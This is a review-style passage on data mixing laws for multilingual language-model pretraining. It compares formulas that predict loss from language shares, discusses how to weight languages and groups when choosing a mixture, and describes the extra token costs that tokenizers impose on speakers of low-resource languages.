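A developer who knows that Swedish text helps a model learn Norwegian still has to decide how much of each to use, and testing many mixtures on a full-size model would cost far too much. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas, often called data mixing laws, that predict a model's loss from the share of each kind of text in its training data. These laws often predict loss to within a few percent, but they are less dependable for choosing the best mixture, and few researchers have tested them on languages with little text.

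### Choosing a mixture with small models

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a range of mixtures with very different shares.
2. Train a small model on each one and measure its loss on held-out text from every language or source.
3. Fit a formula that predicts these losses from the shares.
4. Search the formula for the shares with the lowest total predicted loss, after deciding how much each language's loss counts.
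5. Train the large model on those shares.

Chen and colleagues call the small models proxy models and warn that these only approximate how the large model will respond to a mixture. Some methods adjust the shares during training instead of using a formula. They do this with a proxy model and then use the resulting shares for the large model, or they do it with the large model itself.

Fitting a formula can take a lot of compute. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) performed about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train small models, four times as many as for the 7-billion-parameter model they used to check the predictions. But if that model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did, instead of 150 billion, the small models would have taken only about 4% as much compute as the larger one. Shukor and colleagues also found that about 10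 mixtures were enough to fit the formula for four sources of text, and about 20 for six or eight.

### Laws for sources of text

Researchers first developed most of these laws for sources such as web pages, books and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) presents four of them side by side. In the formulas below, L_i is the loss on source i, p_j is the share of source j in the mixture, and Σ is a sum over all K sources.

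Ye and colleagues proposed an exponential law:

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(Σ t_ij p_j)

The constant c_i is a floor on the loss for source i, k_i scales the part of the loss above that floor, and t_ij describes how source j affects the loss for source i. A negative t_ij means that source j lowers that loss. Suppose that for Norwegian c = 2 and k = 2, and that t is −3 for Norwegian text, −1 for Swedish and 0 for everything else. With 5% Norwegian and 10% Swedish, the predicted loss for Norwegian is 3.56. Raising Swedish to 30% at the expense of the other languages, while keeping Norwegian at 5%, lowers it to 3.28.

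*BiMix* (2024) uses fewer constants. With the number of training tokens, D, in place of training steps, its law is

L_i = (B/D^β + E) × C / p_i^γ

B and β describe how loss falls with more training, and E is the loss that remains. C sets the overall level, and γ describes how quickly loss falls as the source's own share rises. The law does not include the other sources' shares, so it cannot represent Swedish data lowering the loss on Norwegian.

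In its simplest form, RegMix, a method from Liu and colleagues, is a linear regression:

L_i = w_0 + Σ w_j p_j

Here w_0 is a constant and w_j is the change in loss per unit of source j's share. A straight line cannot represent diminishing returns, so the search would normally give the whole mixture to one source. The original implementation avoids this with decision trees, which split the mixtures into groups and can fit curved relationships.

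Shukor and colleagues included model size as well. Their additive law is

L = E + 1 / (Σ C_j p_j^γ_j) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on the kind of text the developer wants the model to handle better, which need not be in the mixture. C_j measures how useful source j is for that text, and γ_j measures how that usefulness changes with the source's share of the mixture. The other terms come from the basic scaling law, with N as the number of parameters. Because the shares and the scale of training are in separate terms, the best mixture is the same at every scale.

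Their joint law keeps this form but lets A and B depend on the mixture:

A = (Σ C_j^A p_j)^γ^A and B = (Σ C_j^B p_j)^γ^B

The superscripts A and B mark separate sets of fitted constants. Under the joint law, a source can be more valuable to a large model than to a small one, so the best mixture can change with scale. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants for each kind of text on which it predicts loss, and the joint law has 33.

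### Why mixing laws work

Dai and Zheng explain the regularity by describing training as learning many separate skills. Basic grammar and arithmetic are useful in almost every source, while rarer skills are useful in only one. After learning the common skills, a model divides its remaining capacity among the rare skills that would lower its training loss most. When one source's share increases, learning its rare skills lowers the loss more, so the model devotes more capacity to them and has less for the other sources.

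Their law has one term for this competition and another for the amount of text:

L_i = c_i / x_i^b_i + A_i / (D p_i)^a_i + E_i

Here x_i is the capacity that goes to source i, and D × p_i is its number of training tokens. The constants c_i, b_i, A_i and a_i describe how hard the source is to learn, and E_i is the floor. If capacity were the only limit, the best mixture would match the importance the developer gives each source. The second term moves training towards sources that are harder to learn.

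The theory offers one possible explanation for the curse of multilinguality. Ignoring shared skills and taking b = 0.35, two equally difficult languages that each make up half the training text each get half the model's capacity. If ten languages with 5% each replace the second one, the first still has half the text but gets only about 36% of the capacity, because a language's capacity rises less than proportionally with its share of the text.

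Dai and Zheng compared the laws using 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the rest.

| Law | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Constants for 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 | 323 |
| RegMix | 6.5% | 0.136 | 289 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 | 34 |
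| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 | 595 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 2.1% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and amount of text | 1.5% | 0.034 | 85 |

The ranking depends partly on the error measure. BiMix has a lower relative error than the exponential law but the largest absolute error of all. The number of constants may also affect the ranking, since the exponential law needs 19 for each source and the additive law 35, with fewer than 64 models to fit them to. In *Aioli* (2024), the exponential law fitted training runs in six data settings with an average R² of 0.991. Its form therefore seems reasonable, but a law that fits observed mixtures well may still predict new ones poorly.

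### Laws for languages

A law with separate constants for every pair of languages soon becomes unmanageable. For 100 languages, the exponential law would need 10,200 constants. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, reduced the number by grouping 23 languages into five families. Their family law is

L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) × p_i^(−γ_i)

L_i is the loss for family i, and p_i is the family's total share. The part in brackets is the basic scaling law for a model trained only on that family, and γ_i describes how much a larger share helps. The fitted γ_i is 0.131 for the Indic family and 0.068 for Germanic, so doubling a family's share lowers its loss by about 9% and 5% respectively.

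The law assumes that a family's loss does not depend on how the rest of the mixture is divided. He and colleagues tested this by fixing the share of Romance languages at 20% or 50% while varying the Germanic and Slavic shares. Romance loss hardly changed. When they split the Indic languages between two groups instead, a larger share for one group clearly helped the other. (Their Indic group also contains Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which linguists place in the separate Dravidian family.)

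The assumption fails for Chinese. Cao and colleagues had found that Japanese data helps a model learn Chinese more than Spanish data does. They then fixed Chinese at 5% of the mixture and varied the Japanese and Spanish shares. The three languages belong to different families, so the family law predicts no change in Chinese loss, but the loss did change, and the law explained none of the variation.

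Their own law, ShapleyLaw, replaces the family's share with a weighted sum:

L_j = (E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D^β_j) × Θ_j^(−γ_j), where Θ_j = Σ p_i φ_ij

L_j is the loss in language j, and p_i is the share of language i. The weight φ_ij is language i's contribution to language j, calculated from Shapley values and scaled so that the largest contributor has a weight of 1. In the earlier invented example of Shapley values, the contributions to Chinese would have weights of 1 from Chinese itself, 0.05 from Japanese and 0.017 from Spanish. A mixture of 50% Chinese, 49.5% Japanese and 0.5% Spanish would have Θ = 0.525. Swapping the Japanese and Spanish shares would lower Θ to 0.508, so the law predicts a higher loss in Chinese. In the experiment with 5% Chinese, ShapleyLaw explained 93% of the variation.

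Longpre and colleagues count tokens instead of shares in ATLAS:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

L is the loss in the target language, D_t is the number of training tokens in that language, and D_i is the number in each of up to three other languages that have their own transfer weight, τ_i. All remaining tokens, D_other, share a single weight, τ_other. The function S reduces the value of repeated text. For example, if a model trains without repetition on 10 billion tokens of Portuguese, 30 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.3, and 60 billion in other languages with a weight of 0.02, it has 10 + 9 + 1.2 = 20.2 billion effective tokens of Portuguese.

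The three helper languages are those that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures. Longpre and colleagues found that choosing them this way worked better than choosing the languages they expected to help most.

The family law and ATLAS make different predictions for languages with a small share of the mixture. Under the family law, an Indic share of 1% gives a loss 83% higher than training entirely on Indic text, however long the training run. Under ATLAS, a language with a 1% share can reach a low loss if the run is long enough and there is enough text in that language. He and colleagues' data support the constant ratio at moderately small shares. When Indic text made up 7.9% of the mixture, Indic loss was 1.41 times its level under Indic-only training in models of both 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters, close to the 1.39 that their fitted γ gives.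 But they kept the number of tokens at 50 billion in that comparison, so it doesn't test longer runs, and 7.9% is far more than most languages receive.

### Predicting a loss and choosing a mixture

Longpre and colleagues tested several scaling laws on mixtures and model sizes that weren't used to fit them. They averaged the results over eight languages, including Hindi and Swahili.

| Law | R² on unseen mixtures | R² on the largest models |
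|---|---|---|
| Basic scaling law | 0.61 | −0.99 |
| Family law | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| ATLAS, adding all other text as one group | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| ATLAS, with separate helper languages | 0.82 | 0.89 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average loss every time. Counting the other languages' text was enough to fix the predictions for large models. Predicting new mixtures well also required separate weights for particular languages, which is further evidence that the choice of other languages in the mixture matters. Even then, ATLAS predicted loss less accurately for new mixtures than for larger models.

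Choosing a mixture is more demanding, because the search picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and that prediction may be low only because the formula is wrong there. Cao and colleagues used several laws to choose the shares of ten languages, then trained a 243-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture. The table gives the sum of the ten losses.

| How the shares were chosen | English share | Malay share | Total loss |
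|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 1.5% | 24.108 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 10.0% | 24.440 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 2 | 13.2% | 2.4% | 24.683 |
| Family law | 14.1% | 10.7% | 24.749 |
| Exponential law | 1.5% | 13.0% | 25.330 |
| ATLAS | 1.5% | 10.5% | 25.353 |
| Shukor and colleagues' method | 1.5% | 1.5% | 25.544 |
| Shares in FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 80.6% | 0.1% | 27.133 |

Only ShapleyLaw beat equal shares, by 1.4%. The other laws still did much better than the corpus's own proportions, which produced the highest total loss. Cao and colleagues fitted the competing laws themselves, and those laws' developers might have got better results. Still, three methods gave English just 1.5% of the mixture, although training on English usually helps with other languages. This suggests that their formulas didn't capture transfer well enough to choose a good mixture.

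The mixture with the lowest total loss is not necessarily best for every language. ShapleyLaw's mixture contained only 1.5% each of French, Spanish and Malay, so the model trained on equal shares of each language might serve speakers of those three better.

### Larger models

The laws differ in whether the best mixture can change as training scales up. For laws that predict loss for one language or source at a time, "best mixture" in the table means the one with the lowest combined loss.

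| Law | Can change with model size? | Can change with training tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, RegMix | not in the formula | not in the formula |
| BiMix | no | yes |
| Additive | no | no |
| Joint | yes | yes |
| Dai and Zheng | yes | yes |
| Family law, ShapleyLaw | yes, with unadjusted losses | yes, with unadjusted losses |
| ATLAS | no | yes |

Ye and colleagues handle scale in a separate step, extrapolating with the basic scaling law. In the family law and ShapleyLaw, the best shares stop changing if the developer divides each loss by the loss of a model trained only on that family or language.

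Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, argue that a formula for predicting a mixture's effect has to include model size. They trained models of three sizes on mathematics and general-knowledge text. Moving from the smallest model to the largest lowered the loss more than moving from the smallest to the middle one, by a factor of 2.4 for mathematics and 4.3 for general knowledge. They infer that larger models do not give every kind of text proportionally more capacity, though this inference depends on the two kinds of text having similar scaling exponents.

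Their law is

L = C + Σ K_i / (r_i^α_i × M^β_i)

M is the model's size, and C, K_i, α_i and β_i are fitted constants. Each r_i is the share of a hidden component, such as reasoning or factual recall, which the fitting procedure infers from the data. The formula multiplies size and share, so the value of a larger share depends on the model's size. The derivation assumes that the components have similar scaling exponents and that their shares vary only mildly between mixtures. Raising a small language's share from 0.1% to 5% could easily violate the second assumption.

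Li and colleagues applied the law to the later part of pretraining, where developers use more selective text. They fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token) and tested it on one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). The five sources were English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge. A model trained on their mixture scored a weighted average of 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for Shukor and colleagues' method, 51.9% for the exponential law and 51.4% for shares optimised on a small model without adjustment. On C-Eval, an exam in Chinese, it scored 65.3%, compared with 62.7% to 63.7% for the others. As models grew, the best share of knowledge text rose while those of mathematics and code fell.

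Other studies also found that predictions from small models carry over fairly well:

| Study | Largest models used for fitting | Larger models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 3 and 7 billion | additive law's errors from 0.3% on web text to 4.5% on Wikipedia |
| Cao and colleagues | 1.46 billion | 3.2 billion | normalised errors from 0.004 in English to 0.018 in Korean |
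| Dai and Zheng | 122 million | 1 billion | same loss as a mixture chosen with the additive law, whose fit included the larger scale |
| He and colleagues | 85 million | 1.2 billion | total normalised loss 0.7% below equal shares |

He et al. conclude that the best shares for a small model also suit a much larger one. Their test could easily have missed a difference, because many mixtures have almost the same total loss. At 85 million parameters, the unweighted sum of the language families' losses was 10.969 with the optimised mixture and 10.974 with equal shares. The losses for individual families differed more. Indic loss was 5% higher with the optimised mixture, which gave Indic languages 12.4% of the training data instead of 20%.

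Dai and Zheng found some benefit in adjusting the mixture for scale. They fitted their law to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose one mixture for that size and another for 700 million, and the second gave a lower loss at 700 million. By contrast, for models trained on both text and images, Shukor and colleagues' additive and joint laws chose mixtures that performed similarly, even though only the joint law adjusts the mixture for scale. The size of the benefit probably depends on the sources, and neither comparison used a set of languages.

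### From loss to useful answers

These laws are useful to speakers only if lower loss leads to better answers. Within one language and task, the link is often strong. Cao and colleagues fitted accuracy = a × e^(−loss) + b, with separate constants a and b for each pairing of language and task. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, the formula explained 86% to more than 99% of the variation in accuracy across five languages. It explained only 68% on a Japanese test of what pronouns refer to.

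The best mixture for average accuracy can still differ greatly from the best one for average loss, and can contain almost no text in some of the languages being averaged. When Cao and colleagues optimised average HellaSwag accuracy in English, German, French, Spanish and Croatian, the best mixture was 95.7% English and 4.0% Croatian, with 0.1% for each of the others. It scored 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares. Random guessing gives 25%, so the best mixture was probably mostly English because the models could improve much more in English than in the other languages.

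The predicted best mixture also depends on which held-out text is used to measure loss. Shukor and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture predicted to minimise average loss over its training sources, and another on the mixture predicted to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text for finetuning. The first scored 32% on MMLU and the second 37%, while a model trained on the corpus in its original proportions scored 25%, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues instead predicted each benchmark score from several losses. Their predictions were accurate for 14 benchmarks, but required more than 200 held-out datasets, which many languages do not have.

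### Languages and shares outside the fit

The experiments cover few mixtures like those in which small languages appear in practice. Shukor et al. kept every source's share above a minimum, such as 10%. He et al. fitted their basic relationship between share and loss to shares of 25% or more. In their test with 50 random mixtures, Cao et al. left out any mixture in which a language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. They note that this limit still admits languages such as Basque and Armenian. Swahili, with 570 million words in FineWeb2, would exceed the limit without repeating data only if the tokenizer split its words into more than 2.6 tokens on average.

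When a language or family has a very small share of the training data, the predicted loss depends heavily on the form of the law. BiMix and the family law predict an infinite loss for a language or family with no training text, even though models can learn something about a language from related ones. The exponential law and ShapleyLaw give finite predictions, but nobody has shown that these are accurate for most small languages. Repeated text adds another error, because Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of new text from each source. ATLAS and the law from Sedova and colleagues do account for repetition.

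Cao and colleagues tested languages missing from the fit. They took English, German, French and Spanish in turn, removed every mixture containing that language from the fitting data, and then predicted the loss for a mixture of that language and its relative. The errors were small, from 0.004 to 0.012. But each missing language had a close relative in the fitting data, and all four have plentiful text. The result is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate for Georgian, which has no large relative, or for a language whose corpus consists mainly of Bible translations.

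None of these studies fitted a scaling law to dialects. A developer could in principle treat Nigerian and American English as separate sources, but would need enough correctly labelled text in each to vary its share of the mixture and measure the model's loss on it. Dai and Zheng's theory also assumes that few rare skills are shared between sources. Its predictions stayed accurate in simulations where up to 40% of rare skills were shared, but dialects of the same language may share a much larger proportion.

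## Whose loss counts when the mixture is chosen

Even with a formula that predicts the loss in every language, a developer must decide how much each language's loss matters before choosing a mixture. The best mixture when languages are weighted by their number of web pages can be a poor one when they are weighted by their number of speakers.

### The weighted objective

Suppose a developer divides a budget of D tokens among several groups, and group g gets n_g of them. The developer gives each group's loss, L_g, a weight, w_g, and looks for the division that minimises

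Σ w_g L_g, with Σ n_g = D

Cao and colleagues write this objective for languages and suggest basing the weights on how real-world text divides among them.

One more token for group g lowers its loss by a small amount, −dL_g/dn_g. If this gain times the weight were larger for Hindi than for French, moving a token from French to Hindi would lower the total. At the best division no such move helps, so for every group that receives text

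w_g × (−dL_g/dn_g) = λ

where λ is the same number for all groups. In other words, the last token spent on each group brings an equal weighted gain. If Spanish text also helps with Portuguese, the gain from a Spanish token includes the weighted gain in Portuguese.

The same condition can be used in reverse to find the weights that would make an existing mixture the best one. Suppose a trillion-token budget is split 98% to one language and 2% to another. Under the basic scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and ignoring transfer, one more token lowers the second language's loss about 200 times as much as it lowers the first's. This split is therefore best only if the developer gives the first language's loss about 200 times the weight of the second's.

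Even when every language has a weight of 1, the unit of loss affects how much each language counts. A Devanagari character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so switching from loss per character to loss per byte divides Hindi's loss by about three and leaves English's almost unchanged. The same improvement in Hindi then lowers the total loss by less, so the search for a mixture gives it less priority.

### The best shares for groups of people

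Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, solved this problem for groups of people. They assume that a model's expected error on group g follows

R_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + c_g / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The constant σ_g² measures how much the group depends on its own data, c_g measures how much it depends on data from any group, and δ_g is a floor. The exponents p and q are the same for every group.

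Each group's weight is γ_g, its share of the population. With n fixed, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the data, so the condition of equal weighted gains becomes

p × γ_g × σ_g² / n_g^(p+1) = λ

Solving for n_g gives the group's best share of the data:

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_k σ_k²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, both groups have the same σ, and p = 0.3. The exponent 1/(p+1) is then 0.769. Raising 0.1 and 0.9 to that power gives 0.170 and 0.922, so the minority's best share of the training data is 0.170 / 1.092, or about 15.6%. This is more than 10% because returns diminish. With a 10:90 split, one more minority example would reduce the population-weighted loss almost twice as much as one more majority example.

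Compared with the 10:90 split, the best division lowers the first term of the minority's error by 12% and raises the majority's by 2%. The population average of that term falls by only 0.6%, so a developer who tracks only the average could easily miss how much the choice affects the minority.

With equal σ, this formula is temperature sampling with τ = p + 1, applied to shares of people instead of shares of web pages. An exponent of p = 0.3 gives τ = 1.3, and Besiroglu and colleagues' data exponent would give 1.37. XLM-R and mT5 used a much higher temperature, 3.33, on web shares. Under the same law with p = 0.3, that temperature is best if the loss on a language with 1,000 times as much web text as another counts about 15 times as much. It therefore gave small languages far more weight than their share of the web.

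### When the formula fails

The result depends heavily on the assumption that σ is equal for both groups. If the minority's σ² were half the majority's, its best share would fall to 9.8%, slightly below its population share, and if it were twice the majority's, the best share would rise to 24%. A group with σ = 0 benefits no more from its own data than from other data, and the formula assigns its data no share of the mixture.

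A single temperature can be right for every dataset size only if the groups' exponents also match, because otherwise the best shares change with the size of the dataset. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to census records, the exponent p was 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men.

The law also treats all data from other groups alike, although Swedish text helps with Norwegian more than most other text does. Extra data can even do harm, as in a collection of skin images from several studies, where leaving out the largest study raised the model's score on the others from 0.890 to 0.905 (1 is perfect). The law also assumes that every training example is new, but a small language may run out of text long before it reaches its best share of the mixture.

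The experiments behind the law were very different from language-model pretraining. Rolf and colleagues used five small labeled datasets of photographs, skin images, book reviews, online-course records and census records. Their main comparisons used between about 3,900 and 50,000 training examples. Average error barely changed over a wide middle range of shares, while individual groups' errors could change considerably.

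They also tried choosing shares from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews in each of two book genres. On average, this gave a lower error in the worse-off genre than either equal or population shares. But the estimates were unstable. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the estimated best share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples.

Later work on classifiers also suggests that the right share depends on the group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its finetuning data included them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its finetuning data included none of them. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters more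 when the pretrained model already represents that group differently from others. If this carries over to pretraining, shares should matter more for distant languages than for close dialects, but their experiments do not test that.

Unequal shares of data can serve groups about as well on average as equal shares. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a simple classifier for many divisions of data among four groups. Equal shares gave an average accuracy across groups of 0.921. A tenth of the divisions, including some very unequal ones, reached at least 0.918.

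### How the aim changes the mixture

Suppose there are two languages, A and B. B has 3% of the web text, 10% of a company's paying users and 40% of the speakers, and A has the rest. The table uses Rolf and colleagues' law with the same σ for both languages and p = 0.3, and ignores transfer and repetition. It shows each language's penalty for limited text, scaled so that a model that devotes its whole budget to that language has a penalty of 1.

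| Aim | Weight on B | B's share of training | Penalty in A | Penalty in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural distribution) | – | 3% | 1.01 | 2.86 |
| Lowest average over web tokens | 3% | 6.5% | 1.02 | 2.28 |
| Lowest average over paying users | 10% | 15.6% | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| Lowest average over speakers | 40% | 42.3% | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Lowest loss in the worse-off language | not fixed | 50% | 1.23 | 1.23 |

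Even a developer who weights loss only by web tokens should give B twice its natural share. Weighting loss by speakers instead of web tokens cuts B's penalty by 43% and raises A's by 16%. Each of the five mixtures is defensible from someone's point of view, and the law gives no basis for choosing between them.

Researchers who measure language technology have faced the same choice. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) scores a technology by its usefulness in each language, weighted by demand. An adjustable setting makes demand either proportional to the number of speakers or equal for all languages. The paper uses the first option because its aim is to measure the benefit to people. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) also looks for the languages where better technology would benefit the most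 people.

A simple count of speakers includes multilingual people more than once. It also treats all speakers alike, although a Catalan speaker who also reads Spanish loses less from a poor Catalan model than someone who speaks only Quechua loses from a poor Quechua one. Weighting all languages equally avoids the counting, but it gives a language with a thousand speakers as much weight as Hindi.

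### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss of any group instead of an average. During training, it raises the weight of any group whose loss is high, so the next updates concentrate on that group.

Raw loss is a poor guide for this, because some text is unpredictable however long a model trains on it. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use excess loss instead, meaning how far a model's loss is above that of a reference model. DoReMi has three steps:

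1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the natural distribution.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. At every step, multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss), counting negative excess as zero, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Average the weights over the whole run and use them as the shares for training the large model.

For example, if three sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, one update changes their weights to 25.8%, 31.6% and 42.6%. (The actual procedure also mixes in a tiny equal share for every source.)

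Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 mostly English sources. They used 280-million-parameter models to find the mixture weights, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with those weights. The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average over five tests than one trained on the Pile's default mixture, and reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Loss was lower than with the default mixture on all 22 sources, although the share of ordinary web pages rose from 11% to 61% and the shares of most other sources shrank.

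Parmar and colleagues tested DoReMi on about 50 languages. It scored 15.8 on TyDi QA, more than 2 points below both temperature sampling and UniMax. On the reasoning test, the gap was under 0.6 points. They blame DoReMi's heavily skewed weights. In a separate test on computer code, DoReMi gave over 80% of the mixture to Markdown, a simple format for documents, leaving too little for the other 42 languages.

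The update rule helps explain such results. It multiplies the weights at every step, so a source that stays furthest behind the reference model keeps gaining weight, which leaves less for the others. The rule doesn't account for how much text a source has or how much training on it helps with other sources.

DoReMi can also give little weight to the languages that a worst-case method seems meant to protect. Suppose the reference model has seen little Yoruba and predicts it badly. The second model samples every source equally, so it may soon predict Yoruba better than the reference does. Yoruba's excess loss then drops to zero and its weight shrinks, even if both models still predict it badly. Parmar and colleagues report overall scores and not the loss in the worst-off language, so their test does not show whether DoReMi failed at its aim.

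Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) avoid the reference model in *GRAPE*. Their method gives priority to the target that is improving most slowly, measured as the fall in its loss divided by its current loss, and raises the share of the training sources that help that target most. They trained small models on six large European languages and measured loss in eight others outside the training mixture, including Turkish, Danish and Ukrainian. Models trained with GRAPE had lower loss in all eight than models trained with equal shares or with DoGE, a method that weights all targets equally. When Turkish lagged, for instance, GRAPE increased the shares of German and French.

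This is more encouraging than the DoReMi result, but three of the eight languages that Fan and colleagues call low-resource, Polish, Dutch and Portuguese, have plenty of web text. In their English experiments, the larger model, with 700 million parameters, tended to concentrate on a single hard task late in training. That could be a problem in a mixture with hundreds of languages, where a model may improve slowly on a noisy corpus however much it trains on it.

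### The developer's case

Companies have reasons to give English a large weight. If most requests arrive in English, a small improvement there reaches more users than a large one in Lao, and paying customers fund the next model. If additional Lao text is noisy or repeated, it lowers the loss less, so even a developer who gives Lao a high weight may stop adding it early. English text also improves performance in many other languages.

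Benchmarks in English strengthen this preference. Xie and colleagues report that the developers of PaLM and GLaM, two older Google models, tuned their mixtures on a set of tests. The choice of tests then sets the weights, and a language without a test gets weight only if its data helps with the tested languages. Foroutan and colleagues observe that developers often raise the English share to protect English performance, which fits this pattern.

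Few companies publish their language shares, so it is hard to check how they balance these reasons. *XDoGE* (2025) describes most multilingual sampling methods as rules of thumb that usually consider only the amount of data and may still favour high-resource languages. A developer who uses such a rule may never have written down a weight for any language.

Current demand is also a questionable guide, because it depends partly on past quality. If a model works badly in Amharic, few people will use it in Amharic, and the low usage will then seem to justify giving the language little text. Counting potential users would avoid this problem, but a company would have to spend money on people who may never become customers.

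The number of people who speak a language does not seem to determine how much investment it receives. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) found as many language models for Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers, as for Igbo, which has about 31 million. The paper calls for transparent ways of allocating resources by need.

### Whether one metric can stand for everyone

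All these objectives assume that the same measure of quality suits every group. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) disputes this, arguing that larger datasets and user populations contain more communities, which can want different and even incompatible things from a model. A rising average score may then hide worse service for people whose idea of quality the metric leaves out.

Groups can differ in which answers they consider right, as well as in how they score on a shared test. Research on fairness in India found that caste and religion matter in ways that Western fairness measures miss, and people from different demographic groups disagree about which comments are hateful. Giving a group more weight does not help if the metric rewards answers that the group considers wrong.

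Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on data mixtures. It seems to apply to loss on held-out text, because someone has to choose the text, though less than to a test of good manners or fairness, since every community presumably wants a model that can predict its language. If the held-out sample for a small language comes mostly from Bible translations, a lower loss shows that the model has become better at predicting scripture, which may matter little to a speaker who wants help with a tax form.

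Diaz and Madaio suggest letting communities help choose the metrics, and judging a model by how well it serves the worst-off group on that group's own terms. They acknowledge that methods for settling conflicts of values, such as town halls and design workshops, mostly suit small groups. Developers may also not know about some communities, and some communities may not want anyone to collect their data. Some communities hold hateful values, and a developer who always judged models by the worst-off group would have to serve those communities too.

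## Gaps in accuracy and cost between languages, dialects and countries

People who write in a language with little training text generally get fewer correct answers from a model. Many also need more tokens for the same message, so they pay more and wait longer. These two problems don't always affect the same languages. In tests of African languages, Amharic is one of the most expensive to use but has middling accuracy, while Wolof is fairly cheap and has very poor accuracy.

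### How a tokenizer cuts some languages into more pieces

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Silfverström (2026) describes the usual way to build this list in *The Nordic token tax*. A program starts with single letters, finds the two pieces that most often appear next to each other in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the list. It repeats this until the list is full, at about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-6.1.

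Suppose the sample contains the English word "rain" 1,000 times and its Swahili equivalent, "mvua", 20 times, and the list has room for three more entries. Joining the four letters of "rain" takes three steps, and at each step its pairs are more frequent than those in "mvua", so English gets all three entries. "Rain" becomes one token, while "mvua" remains four tokens. The same thing happens in real vocabularies. GPT-6.1 has a single token for "meeting" but splits the Swedish "mötet" into "mö" and "tet".

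Text in a language with its own script can take far more tokens. Many tokenizers fall back on single bytes for rare characters. An Amharic character takes three bytes, so a tokenizer with few Amharic entries may need two or three tokens for each one.

Companies usually charge by the token. Models also write one token at a time and can take only a limited number into account at once, called the context window. A text that needs twice as many tokens therefore costs about twice as much, takes about twice as long to write and uses twice as much of the window.

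### What the extra tokens cost

Even speakers of well-documented languages pay more than English speakers. Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve recent models from nine laboratories. Swedish needed 32% to 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many. A context window therefore holds 60% to 76% as much content in Swedish as in English.

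In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) tested 11 tokenizers on translated sentences in 19 African languages. Every tokenizer needed more tokens per word for each of these languages than for English. The table shows results for the tokenizer of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| Language | Tokens per word | Compared with English | Words that fit in the window |
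|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 78,000 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 57,000 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 2.26 | 47,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,000 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 8.92 | 12,000 |

N'Ko is a West African script for Bambara and related languages. Bambara written in Latin letters needs only 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English.

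Somide also estimates the annual bill for a service that handles a million requests a month, with 1,000 words in each request and each reply. At the prices he assumed for GPT-5, it would cost about $183,000 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Exchange rates can add to the expense, since companies usually set these prices in dollars. Between January 2024 and June 2026 the dollar rose from 900 to 1,360 Nigerian naira, which by itself made the same service 51% more expensive for a Nigerian company.

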